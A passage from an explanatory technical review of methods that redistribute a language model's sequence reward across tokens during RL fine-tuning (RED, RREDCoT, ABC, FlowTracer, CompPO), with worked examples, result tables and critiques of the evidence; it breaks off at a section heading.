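$$\tilde r_t = R(x,y_{\le t}) - R(x,y_{\le t-1}).$$

Suppose the reward model outputs 0.1 after the prompt alone, and then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after the three tokens of a response. The token rewards are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5, and their sum telescopes:

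$$(0.5-0.1)+(0.4-0.5)+(0.9-0.4) = 0.9-0.1 = 0.8.$$

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the total. If the two intermediate scores had been 5 and −3, the token rewards would have been 4.9, −8 and 3.9, but the total would still have been 0.8. Like RUDDER's correction at the end of an episode, this cancellation preserves the total without ensuring that it is divided correctly among the tokens.

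The total is 0.1 less than the sequence score, and this difference is the score of the bare prompt. RED is therefore not strictly return-equivalent, but the difference is the same for every response to the same prompt, so it doesn't change which response is best.

Li and colleagues illustrate RED's aim with a question about whether Walt Disney originally created Mickey Mouse. Their example answer starts with "Yes", and RED is meant to give that word the largest share of the reward because it largely decides the score.

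RED uses an existing reward model without further training. Zhang describes it as a small regression probe trained on the reward model's internal representations, but Li and colleagues reuse the model's existing output layer. RED therefore needs very little extra computation. The lack of further training is also its main difference from RUDDER, which trained an LSTM to predict the return at every step. An ordinary reward model has learned only to score finished responses.

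### How token rewards enter the update

PPO usually estimates a token's advantage by adding up the critic's prediction errors from that token onwards, with less weight on more distant ones. In RED's experiments, the weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each token of distance. If the only reward is the sequence score, its direct weight in the advantage of a token 100 places from the end is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The rest of that token's advantage estimate depends on what the critic has learned. With RED, the token's own score change counts at full weight immediately.

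A perfect critic would remove this benefit because it would predict the token rewards as well. Li and colleagues prove that every exact advantage would then be unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from how token rewards interact with an imperfect critic.

The team also tried RED with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which has no critic. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt, four in these experiments, and subtracts from each return the average return of the others. If RLOO uses whole-response returns, RED can't change the advantages. For example, if four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prompt scores 0.1, the first response has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. RED lowers all four returns by the prompt's score of 0.1, so the advantage is still 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

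Token rewards matter in RLOO only if credit varies within the response. One way to vary it is to give each token its reward-to-go, which is the final score minus the score of the prefix before that token. The prefix score then acts as a baseline. In the three-token example, the rewards-to-go would be 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5. Li and colleagues spell out their algorithm only for PPO, so it is unclear what their RLOO version does. On the training prompts of one dataset, the average score was 1.264 for RLOO and 0.298 for RLOO with RED, which suggests that more than the totals changed. On another dataset the two scores were almost identical, at 0.192 and 0.189.

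### RED against PPO

The main experiments used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two tasks: answering questions from a dataset called Nectar, and summarising Reddit posts from one called TL;DR. The average reward-model scores on test prompts were:

| Task and base model | Before RL | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | 3.475 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 5.625 |
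| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | −1.014 | 4.155 | 4.504 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.986 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | −3.022 | 0.623 | 1.668 |

RED scored higher in all six cases, although the difference was negligible with LLaMA on TL;DR. But these are reward-model scores, which training is designed to raise, and a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer.

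The team therefore asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. With LLaMA on Nectar, the share of wins rose from 33.5% for PPO to 59.5% with RED, and losses fell from 31.5% to 20.5%. The newer base models gained much less. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, wins rose from 38% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. With Qwen2.5, the margin of wins over losses shrank slightly, from 6.5 to 5 percentage points.

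GPT-4 also compared RED with PPO directly:

| Task and base model | RED better | Tie | PPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | 33.0% | 47.5% | 19.5% |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 41.0% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 51.5% | 5.0% | 43.5% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 51.5% | 2.5% | 46.0% |

All of these percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 comparisons per row. If so, chance alone would seldom produce leads as large as those on Nectar but could easily produce those on TL;DR. Twenty human raters, with ten questions each, also preferred RED to PPO, by 42% to 23.5% on Nectar and by 46.5% to 36.5% on TL;DR.

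The evidence that RED improves on PPO is fairly good for Nectar and weak for TL;DR. It is less clear that better credit assignment explains the improvement. PPO with RED moved further from the starting model early in training, and the paper's plots generally show higher scores at greater distances. Both methods used the same settings, so RED may have worked partly like a larger learning rate.

Another test by Li and colleagues raises a similar concern. They added back the missing prompt score, spread evenly over the tokens, so that the total matched the original score exactly. In theory this should not change which policy is best, but the Nectar score with LLaMA fell from 3.475 to 2.772, a drop equal to about a third of RED's lead over PPO. The team sees this as a benefit of leaving the prompt score out. It also shows that a supposedly neutral change can shift the results in this set-up substantially.

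### Two conflicting rewards

In a separate experiment, the team trained models to be both helpful and harmless. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored harm, and RED redistributed each score separately. The team combined the two using either fixed weights or a weight on harm that was adjusted during training.

| Base model and algorithm | Weights | Helpfulness, without and with RED | Safe responses, without and with RED |
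|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, PPO | Fixed | 1.675, 1.714 | 50.3%, 54.9% |
| LLaMA, PPO | Adjusted | 1.382, 1.549 | 67.2%, 67.3% |
| LLaMA, RLOO | Fixed | 1.326, 2.270 | 44.2%, 37.0% |
| LLaMA3, PPO | Fixed | 14.870, 14.242 | 58.2%, 65.3% |
| LLaMA3, PPO | Adjusted | 15.363, 16.571 | 51.6%, 57.3% |

With PPO, RED raised the share of safe responses in every case, though one increase was trivial, and it lowered helpfulness in one case. With RLOO, it made the model much more helpful but less safe than before reinforcement learning, when 45.1% of responses were safe. Redistribution can speed up progress towards a combined reward, but it doesn't set how that reward weighs helpfulness against harm. GPT-4 was told to put harmlessness first, and it still chose RED's responses in all five direct comparisons, including the one with RLOO.

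### RREDCoT

RED needs a reward model that can score any text. Training on mathematics often has only an answer checker, which can't score half a solution. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model's own probabilities instead. It derives its method from the optimal redistribution in RUDDER, which Sepp Hochreiter also co-wrote.

RREDCoT is for reasoning models, which write a long trace of intermediate thinking before they give an answer. In RUDDER's formula, each piece of the trace should receive the change it makes to the value of the prefix. At any point the model can either answer or go on thinking, so the value has two parts: what the model can expect from answering now, and what it can expect from continuing. The method estimates both parts with a known correct answer $y^\star$ and a worked solution $u^\star$ from the training data:

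1. It divides the trace into segments.
2. At each boundary, it measures how probable the model finds the reference answer.
3. At each boundary, it also measures how probable the model finds the reference solution.
4. It adds the changes in these two quantities across each segment and rescales the results into weights.
5. It multiplies the response's GRPO advantage by these weights.

For example, if the probability of the reference answer is 0.2 before a segment and 0.6 after it, the segment earns 0.4 from step 2.

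Measuring these probabilities is relatively fast because the model only reads existing text. For traces from 500 competition problems, VinePPO-style sampling of 20 new continuations at every boundary took about 80 GPU-hours, while RREDCoT's calculation took about 0.3. Training with RREDCoT still needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as plain GRPO, but no more peak memory.

Scoring the partial response at every token would take thousands of evaluations per trace, so the choice of boundaries matters. RREDCoT first splits the trace at simple markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, until it reaches the desired number of segments. This is meant to keep boundaries near points where the trace could have gone in several directions. Entropy alone would be misleading,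 because a model can be unsure which of two synonyms to use even when the choice doesn't affect what follows.

### The reference solution and its bias

The estimate for continuing to think is

$$\hat v(s_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u^\star,y^\star)} p(u^\star\mid s_t)\,p(y^\star\mid s_t,u^\star)\,\zeta(y^\star),$$

where $N$ is the number of reference pairs, usually one, and $\zeta$ is the score of the answer. The published algorithm simplifies this to the probability of the reference solution, $p(u^\star\mid s_t)$.

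The true value would count every successful solution the model might write, but the estimate counts only the reference solutions. Scores are never negative, so leaving solutions out makes the estimate too low. This error varies between partial responses, so it doesn't fully cancel when the method takes differences. But Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that similar solutions become more or less probable together, so changes in the reference solution's probability should indicate changes in the whole group's.

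The argument fails when a problem has several very different solutions. Suppose the reference solves a geometry problem with coordinates, and the model starts a valid proof with similar triangles. The reference solution becomes less probable, so this part of the estimate penalizes the segment even if the segment made success more likely. The team accepts that the estimates "could even be nonsensical" in such cases, but expects these cases to be rare in mathematics.

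The method also needs good references. In one mathematics dataset the team inspected, almost all the trivial-looking questions labeled "Hard" and lacking a worked solution had wrong answers. If no reference solution exists, the team suggests searching for one or using the model's own correct answers, though the second option works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

Another problem is that the rescaled weights may not add up to 1, as they must for each response to keep its total credit. The main experiment divides each change by the sum of the absolute changes. For changes of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5, that sum is 1, so the weights equal the changes and add up to only 0.8. GRPO also gives wrong responses a negative advantage, so the formula, taken literally, would make a segment of a wrong response less likely if that segment had made the correct answer more likely.

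### RREDCoT against GRPO

The main experiment trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. The share of correct answers was:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.908 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.583 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.267 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Minerva | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
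| MATH-500 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.823 |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five tests. AIME, an American school competition, has only 30 questions a year, and the model attempted each one eight times. Out of these 240 attempts, RREDCoT got 14 more right in 2024, 4 fewer in 2025 and 8 more in 2026. The table gives one figure per method, with no measure of how much the results would vary between training runs.

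The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of redistribution. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but RREDCoT used more computation and learned from worked solutions that GRPO never saw. From the description, it may also have based the sequence reward on the probability of the reference answer, while GRPO used only an answer checker. The learning rates differed too, though this seems fair because GRPO did worse at RREDCoT's lower rate.

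In a smaller experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues calculated the weights from the model's own final answer instead of a reference, so that a segment counted for more if it led towards that answer, right or wrong. This also avoids the odd effect on wrong responses, because the segments that led to a wrong answer receive the largest penalties. The resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat published GRPO-trained models of the same size on three of five tests and lost on two. These results are promising, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from better credit assignment.

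### Implicit rewards

Another approach makes the sequence score a sum of token rewards from the start. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its implicit score for a response is $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score is also a sum over tokens. A token that is twice as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ contributes $0.69\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues interpret these log-ratios as token-level credit in *From r to Q*, and methods such as PRIME learn them from the results of answer checkers instead of preferences.

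Implicit rewards have a mixed record. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained implicit and ordinary reward models on the same data. The implicit models relied more on superficial features of the wording and were often less accurate, especially on paraphrased or translated responses. But when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code, they did as well as ordinary reward models or better. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes the token-level signal as noisy and often poor at generalising.

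### Can a reward model score half a response?

RED pays out changes in partial scores, so it matters whether those scores mean anything. Standard training puts no direct constraint on them.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this with pairs of responses where one was known to be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a reward model scored the better response higher, first with whole responses and then with only half of each. The last column is for models that Nikulkov trained to score both whole and partial responses.

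| Base model | Standard | Implicit | Trained on partial responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9, 48.0 | 78.2, 73.6 | 84.2, 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3, 52.0 | 83.0, 77.8 | 90.4, 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5, 60.1 | 82.6, 78.3 | 93.6, 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6, 51.1 | 84.4, 79.8 | 92.5, 84.7 |

Halfway through a response, most of the standard models were close to chance, which is 50%. The first halves did contain useful information, since the other two kinds of model learned to use it from the same data.

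Nikulkov also measured the average squared change in score from one token to the next, which equals the average squared token reward under RED. For the standard Llama model it was 9.18, so a typical token reward would be about 3 points up or down. That is nearly as large as the typical gap between a partial score and the final one, about 3.7 points. Most tokens in a response are filler, so much of the reward RED would assign with this reward model is noise. After the extra training, the typical change was about 0.24.

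Other measurements look more favourable. *InCo-DPO* (2025) took five responses per prompt and found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and the final score, although some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made the two scores identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested 50 prompts and found that the correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. If these figures pool different prompts, they may partly reflect prompts whose responses all score well. More importantly for RED, a partial score can track the final score quite closely and still fluctuate from token to token. As with RUDDER's feedforward predictors, a small error in a score can be large relative to the difference between successive scores.

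Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models favoured the opening of the better response in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. But strong language models, standing in for human judges, picked that opening less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65% after 50. A good response can start badly, so a low figure for a short prefix doesn't prove that the reward model is at fault.

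RED kept its lead over PPO after Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, so that lead doesn't show that its partial scores are accurate. RREDCoT avoids reward models but needs well-calibrated probabilities from the language model. Its estimates agreed better with sampled values late in the trace than early in it.

### Training for partial responses

Nikulkov's remedy adds two terms to the usual loss. One penalises the gap between each partial score and the final score, so the partial score that minimises it is the average final score of responses that begin that way. The other penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. These are the two standard ways of training a critic, so the reward model also learns to be a value function. The method needs no new labels or architectural changes.

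The partial scores are still only approximate. Nikulkov found that their errors correlated with the scores, which wouldn't happen if the scores were true averages. Accuracy also depends on the training data. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a model trained on that dataset identified the better response from the first half only 66.1% of the time, and one trained on different data did so 58% of the time. The averages also describe the responses in the training data, while a policy's own continuations change as it learns.

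Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, can learn the quantity needed for redistribution more directly. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability of a correct final answer given the solution so far, which its model learns from sampled continuations. When the reward comes from an answer checker, RUDDER's optimal redistribution gives each step the change in this probability. The extra supervision takes a lot of resources but is useful. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on final outcomes, averaged 44.9 points out of 100, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained with labels for individual steps averaged 73.5.

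Better partial scores did not produce a better policy in Nikulkov's PPO experiment. The reward model, with a small trainable addition, also served as the critic. A judge preferred the resulting language model in 33.7% of comparisons and the one trained with ordinary PPO in 34.3%. A version without the trainable addition reached similar reward scores while cutting peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. But these experiments used the partial scores only to predict the return, and Nikulkov leaves training on the score changes as rewards to future work.

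## How is attention turned into token rewards?

Attention-based methods need only a score for the finished response, which they divide among its tokens using attention weights that the network has already computed. Prefix scoring also needs the reward model to be able to judge unfinished responses.

These numbers are attention weights. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's representation by mixing in information from that token and earlier ones. For token $t$, the layer computes a weighted average of one vector per token, with weights

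$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}.$$

The query $q_t$ and the key $k_i$ are vectors of length $d$ that the layer derives from the two tokens' representations. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel.

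### Attention Based Credit

Chan and colleagues turned these weights into token rewards with a method called Attention Based Credit (ABC). A reward model reads its score off the last token's representation, so ABC uses the weights that the last token gives to the others:

1. It takes those weights from the reward model's final layer.
2. It averages them over the heads.
3. It drops the prompt's tokens and rescales the rest, so that the response's weights add up to 1.
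4. It multiplies each weight by the sequence score.
5. It mixes the result with the original reward, which arrives only at the end.

If $\alpha_t$ is the rescaled weight of token $t$ and $R$ is the sequence score, the token reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\cdot\mathbf{1}[t=T].$$

The last factor is 1 for the final token and 0 for all others. The final token receives the whole score when $\beta=0$, and attention alone determines the split when $\beta=1$. The rewards add up to $R$ in both cases, and the team argues that ABC leaves the best policies unchanged.

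Suppose a reward model gives the five-token review "A truly moving film." a score of 2. The prompt's tokens receive 20% of the attention, so ABC divides the other weights by 0.8:

| Token | Attention weight | Rescaled weight | Reward, β = 1 | Reward, β = 0.5 | Reward-to-go, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| truly | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| moving | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
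| film | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| . | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.6 |

"Moving" receives the largest reward when β is 1. But if training credits each token with the full sum of rewards from that token onward, "A" still gets the most credit, because every reward in the response comes at or after it. How the reward is split matters more under PPO, which gives less weight to distant rewards.

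In ABC, each token's reward depends on the whole response. The attention weights must add up to 1, so if the review had another sentence, the new words would take some of the weight from the earlier ones. "Moving" could then earn 0.8 in one review and 0.2 in another, even if both reviews scored 2 and were identical up to that word. RUDDER uses prediction differences instead, partly to avoid this kind of variation.

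### ABC's first results

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with plain PPO and with a method that spreads the score evenly over the response. They used the same PPO settings for all three methods and tested them on three tasks:

- **Film reviews.** GPT-2, a small language model, learned to write positive reviews. The score came from a sentiment classifier.
- **Summaries.** GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts from TL;DR. A reward model trained on human comparisons scored the summaries.
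- **Dialogue.** A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single requests, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored how helpful it was.

The average scores during training, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Task | ABC | Plain PPO | Even spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

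ABC's lead is clear on film reviews, where it reached plain PPO's best score in fewer than half as many steps. The average score on this task also rose steadily as β increased to 1, which favours using attention. On summaries the intervals overlap, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

On dialogue, ABC beat plain PPO by 0.77. Spreading the reward evenly across tokens beat plain PPO by 0.66, about 86% of ABC's gain, without using any information about which tokens mattered. An automated judge, AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred the ABC model's answers to the plain PPO model's 69% of the time, but it compared only these two models, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference came from attention.

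### Why even spreading helps

Spreading the score evenly gives each token the same reward but not the same credit, because the reward-to-go falls steadily from the full score at the first token to a small fraction of it at the last.

Spreading the score evenly helps because PPO discounts distant prediction errors. With RED's settings, a score given at the end has a direct weight of only about 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. If the score of a 150-token response is spread evenly, the shares given to that token and the tokens after it contribute about 13%, so the advantage depends less on the critic. In the dialogue experiment, the critic's error was much lower with ABC than with plain PPO, which Chan and colleagues attribute to less noisy training targets.

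They also varied the length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. Plain PPO became less stable as the reviews got longer, and many runs found a good policy and then lost it. The runs that succeeded did about as well as those with short reviews. ABC and spreading the reward evenly both scored higher on longer reviews and remained stable, so attention wasn't necessary for stability. They didn't search extensively for better settings, and some tuning might have made plain PPO stable too.

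### Limits of ABC

Attention weights are never negative, so every token reward has the same sign as the sequence score. A clumsy phrase in a review with a score of 2 still gets a positive reward, and a large one if it receives a lot of attention. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a response with both good and bad parts tends to score near zero, so its token rewards are small.

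A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, which makes this worse. If every score rose by 5, a response that scored −2 would score 3, and ABC would reward all the tokens it used to penalise. RED is unaffected, because subtracting each partial score from the next cancels the constant.

ABC also requires the reward model and the language model to use the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Otherwise the weights would belong to different pieces of text from those the language model chose. This requirement rules out many ready-made reward models. The team warns that optimising a reward model more effectively could make its mistakes easier to exploit, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

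### Later tests of ABC

Li and colleagues included ABC in their experiments with RED. It lowered the average reward-model score in all six comparisons:

| Task, base model and algorithm | Before RL | Without ABC | With ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA, PPO | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3, PPO | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 |
| Nectar, LLaMA, RLOO | −1.845 | −0.079 | −0.724 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA, PPO | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 |
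| TL;DR, LLaMA3, PPO | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA, RLOO | −0.051 | 0.202 | 0.197 |

ABC's losses on Nectar are large. With LLaMA3, it finished slightly below the model it started from. GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers in 52.5% of comparisons and ABC's in 28%. The differences on TL;DR are smaller, and GPT-4's judgments didn't always match the reward model's. With LLaMA and PPO, ABC beat the starting model in 60.5% of comparisons, compared with 56.5% for plain PPO.

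Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, also tested ABC, as a rival to their method based on Shapley values. They reused ABC's published code for film reviews and dialogue, but had trouble reproducing its results on summaries and switched to another implementation with a smaller model. SCAR's co-author Shuyuan Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, lists the average test scores over five runs:

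| Task | ABC | Plain PPO | Even spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 |
| Summaries | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 |
| Dialogue | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 |

ABC did better than plain PPO on film reviews and summaries but worse on dialogue. It beat spreading the reward evenly across tokens on all three tasks, although on film reviews the gap was smaller than the variation in ABC's own results.

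### What could explain the disagreement?

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Chan and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole of training, which favours a method that learns quickly even if the others catch up. The later figures are for trained models on test prompts. On dialogue, ABC's score was almost the same in both papers, at 6.55 and 6.59, while plain PPO's was 5.78 in one and 6.93 in the other. This is consistent with ABC speeding up learning without improving the final result, and Chan and colleagues didn't expect big improvements in final performance. But faster learning can't explain why ABC made no progress on Nectar with LLaMA3.

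The baselines also ranked differently in the two papers. On film reviews, spreading the reward evenly did worse than plain PPO in the first paper but better in the second, although the second team used the first team's code. ABC had the highest average of the three methods in both papers, so its advantage on film reviews is the best-supported result.

ABC may also do poorly because the attention falls on the wrong tokens. Cao and colleagues show a review in which ABC gives a large share of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to the important words before it. If this example is typical, ABC leaves almost the whole reward at the end. That would explain why it sometimes doesn't help, but not why it does harm, since plain PPO also leaves the reward there.

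Li and colleagues suggest that attention fails to capture the reward model's true credit and so misleads the policy. Their noise experiment complicates this explanation, because RED still outperformed plain PPO after they added random errors to its token rewards. But random errors tend to cancel out over many responses, so attention could do more damage if it consistently gave high weight to the same irrelevant kinds of token.

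Negative scores might also explain why ABC failed with LLaMA on Nectar, but ABC failed with LLaMA3 too, where the average response started at 2.513. With LLaMA, the average started at −1.845, so ABC would have penalised every token in a typical response, including the good ones.

The type of task may matter more. A sentiment classifier's score can depend on a few emotional words, which attention could pick out, while the quality of a long answer depends on how its parts fit together. This would fit ABC's success on film reviews and its failure on Nectar. But the teams' experiments differed in task, model and code, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

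### Using the policy's own attention

ABC can't be used with an answer checker, which has no attention weights. The language model being trained does have them, and using them would also avoid the problem of mismatched tokenisers. Chan and colleagues tried this in a variant called ABC-D. One version averages the model's attention over the course of generating the response, and another uses its attention when predicting the final token.

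They expected ABC-D to work less well because the policy's attention serves to predict the next word and isn't directly connected to the reward, but they hoped it would at least give less weight to filler words. On film reviews, both versions did slightly better than spreading the reward evenly and about as well as plain PPO, though the runs overlapped a lot. The reward model's attention therefore contained useful information that the policy's did not.

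Later methods for mathematical reasoning use the policy's attention more selectively. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) multiplies the usual advantages by a larger factor at certain tokens. One variant picks tokens where the distance the model attends over drops sharply. Another picks "anchors", tokens that strongly influence later ones. If the words just before an anchor largely determine it, they get some of its extra credit. Reading the attention takes one pass over the finished response, whereas generating the response can take thousands.

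### Tracing attention to the answer

A token can attract a lot of attention from a line of reasoning that the model later abandons. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) try to exclude such dead ends with FlowTracer. This method treats attention as a network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and keeps only the routes that lead from the prompt to the final answer.

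Let $W_{ik}$ be the attention that a later token $k$ gives to an earlier token $i$, averaged over heads and the middle third of the layers. FlowTracer first works backwards from the answer to compute how much of each token's influence reaches it:

$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k),$$

with $h=1$ at the answer in the simplest case of a one-token answer. It then rescales the connections:

$$W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}.$$

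The rescaled connections out of each token add up to 1, so no flow is lost. Finally, the method sends one unit of flow from the prompt and measures how much passes through each token.

For example, a sequence might have a prompt token Q, two reasoning tokens A and B, and an answer Z. A attends only to Q. B gives 0.7 of its attention to Q and 0.3 to A, and Z gives 0.2 to Q, 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. Computed backwards from Z, $h$ is 0.1 for B, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 for A, and 1 for Q. Of the flow leaving Q, 73% goes to A, 7% to B and 20% directly to Z. B also receives 3% through A, so A carries 73% of the total flow and B carries 10%.

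FlowTracer ranks the response's tokens by flow and multiplies the GRPO update by 1.5 for the top 40%, leaving the other tokens at a weight of 1. This reinforces high-flow tokens more in correct responses and penalizes them more in wrong ones. The average weight rises from 1 to 1.2, which changes the total credit, so this is not strictly reward redistribution.

A larger average weight could help simply by making bigger updates, so it is important that Dong and colleagues also tried boosting random tokens. They compared average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with responses of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens:

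| Tokens with extra weight | Qwen3-4B, 1K | Qwen3-4B, 8K | Qwen3-8B, 1K | Qwen3-8B, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| Highest attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Highest flow | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Boosting random tokens made little difference, so the choice of tokens matters. Simple attention scores account for well over half of the gain with the smaller model, but less than half with the larger one. FlowTracer also raised accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, from 52.6% to 63.2%. It made each training step only 2% to 5% longer.

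The method is sensitive to its settings. With Qwen3-8B and short responses, boosting the top 40% of tokens gave an average of 43.4, compared with 40.1 for the top 20% and 40.2 for the top 60%. With Qwen3-4B, raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 lowered the average from 39.4 to 33.3, well below plain GRPO. Using the raw flow values as weights lowered it further, to 28.7, because a few tokens carry most of the flow. The flow is therefore useful as a rough ranking but not as a measure of how much credit each token deserves. The team compared these settings on the same five tests it used for the main results, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated.

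### Why does boosting punctuation help?

High-flow tokens are often punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated symbols, while ordinary nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Qwen3-4B averaged 37.1 with GRPO and 39.4 with the full method. When Dong and colleagues boosted only high-flow punctuation and other structural marks, it averaged 38.8. Structural marks alone gave about three-quarters of the full method's gain over GRPO. Boosting only high-flow content words gave an average of 37.6.

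This is surprising from the point of view of credit assignment. In the 6 × 7 example, the full stop had an advantage of zero because the choice of punctuation didn't affect the score. The team's explanation is that the model gathers information at punctuation marks and passes it on to later tokens. To test this, they blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to grade-school problems and let the model regenerate the rest:

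| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

This is good evidence that the model uses the information stored at high-flow positions. But credit belongs to the choice of a token, and the experiment didn't change which tokens were chosen. A comma can hold a summary of the preceding clause even if a semicolon would have held it just as well. A line break may be different, because it can end one step and begin another. The results show that boosting these tokens improves training, but they don't show that the model made its decisive choices at those positions.

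FlowTracer also requires the answer to be located in the text, which is easy in mathematics but much harder in an essay or a conversation. When the final answer is wrong, the method gives a heavier penalty to the tokens that led to it, even if some of the steps were correct.

### CompPO

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) leaves the reward at the end of the sequence and uses attention to control how quickly credit decays going back through earlier tokens. Its method, CompPO, replaces PPO's fixed per-token decay factor with one that depends on how concentrated the policy's attention is.

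Suppose a token can attend to $n_t$ positions, and gives position $i$ a share $a_{ti}$ of its attention in the final layer. CompPO measures concentration as

$$c_t=\frac{\log\left(n_t\sum_i a_{ti}^2\right)}{\log n_t}.$$

This is 0 if the attention is spread evenly and 1 if it all goes to one position. With ten positions, half of the attention on one and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, $c_t$ is about 0.44. The method then turns concentration into a gate,

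$$\kappa_t=0.1+0.8\,\sigma\big(4(c_t-0.5)\big),$$

which ranges from about 0.20 to 0.80. In the example it is about 0.46. The estimated advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+0.95\,\kappa_t\hat A_{t+1},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\kappa_tV(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

In CompPO, a token with scattered attention has a low gate, which weakens the credit that flows from later tokens to that token and everything before it. The gate depends on how concentrated the attention is and not on which earlier tokens receive it, whereas ABC uses where the attention falls.

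CompPO also introduces a new critic that reuses the policy's internal representations instead of requiring another large network, and adds less than 0.5% to the number of parameters. The critic uses attention to combine information from earlier tokens, and a gate determines how much the value estimate relies on this combined history.

### CompPO's results

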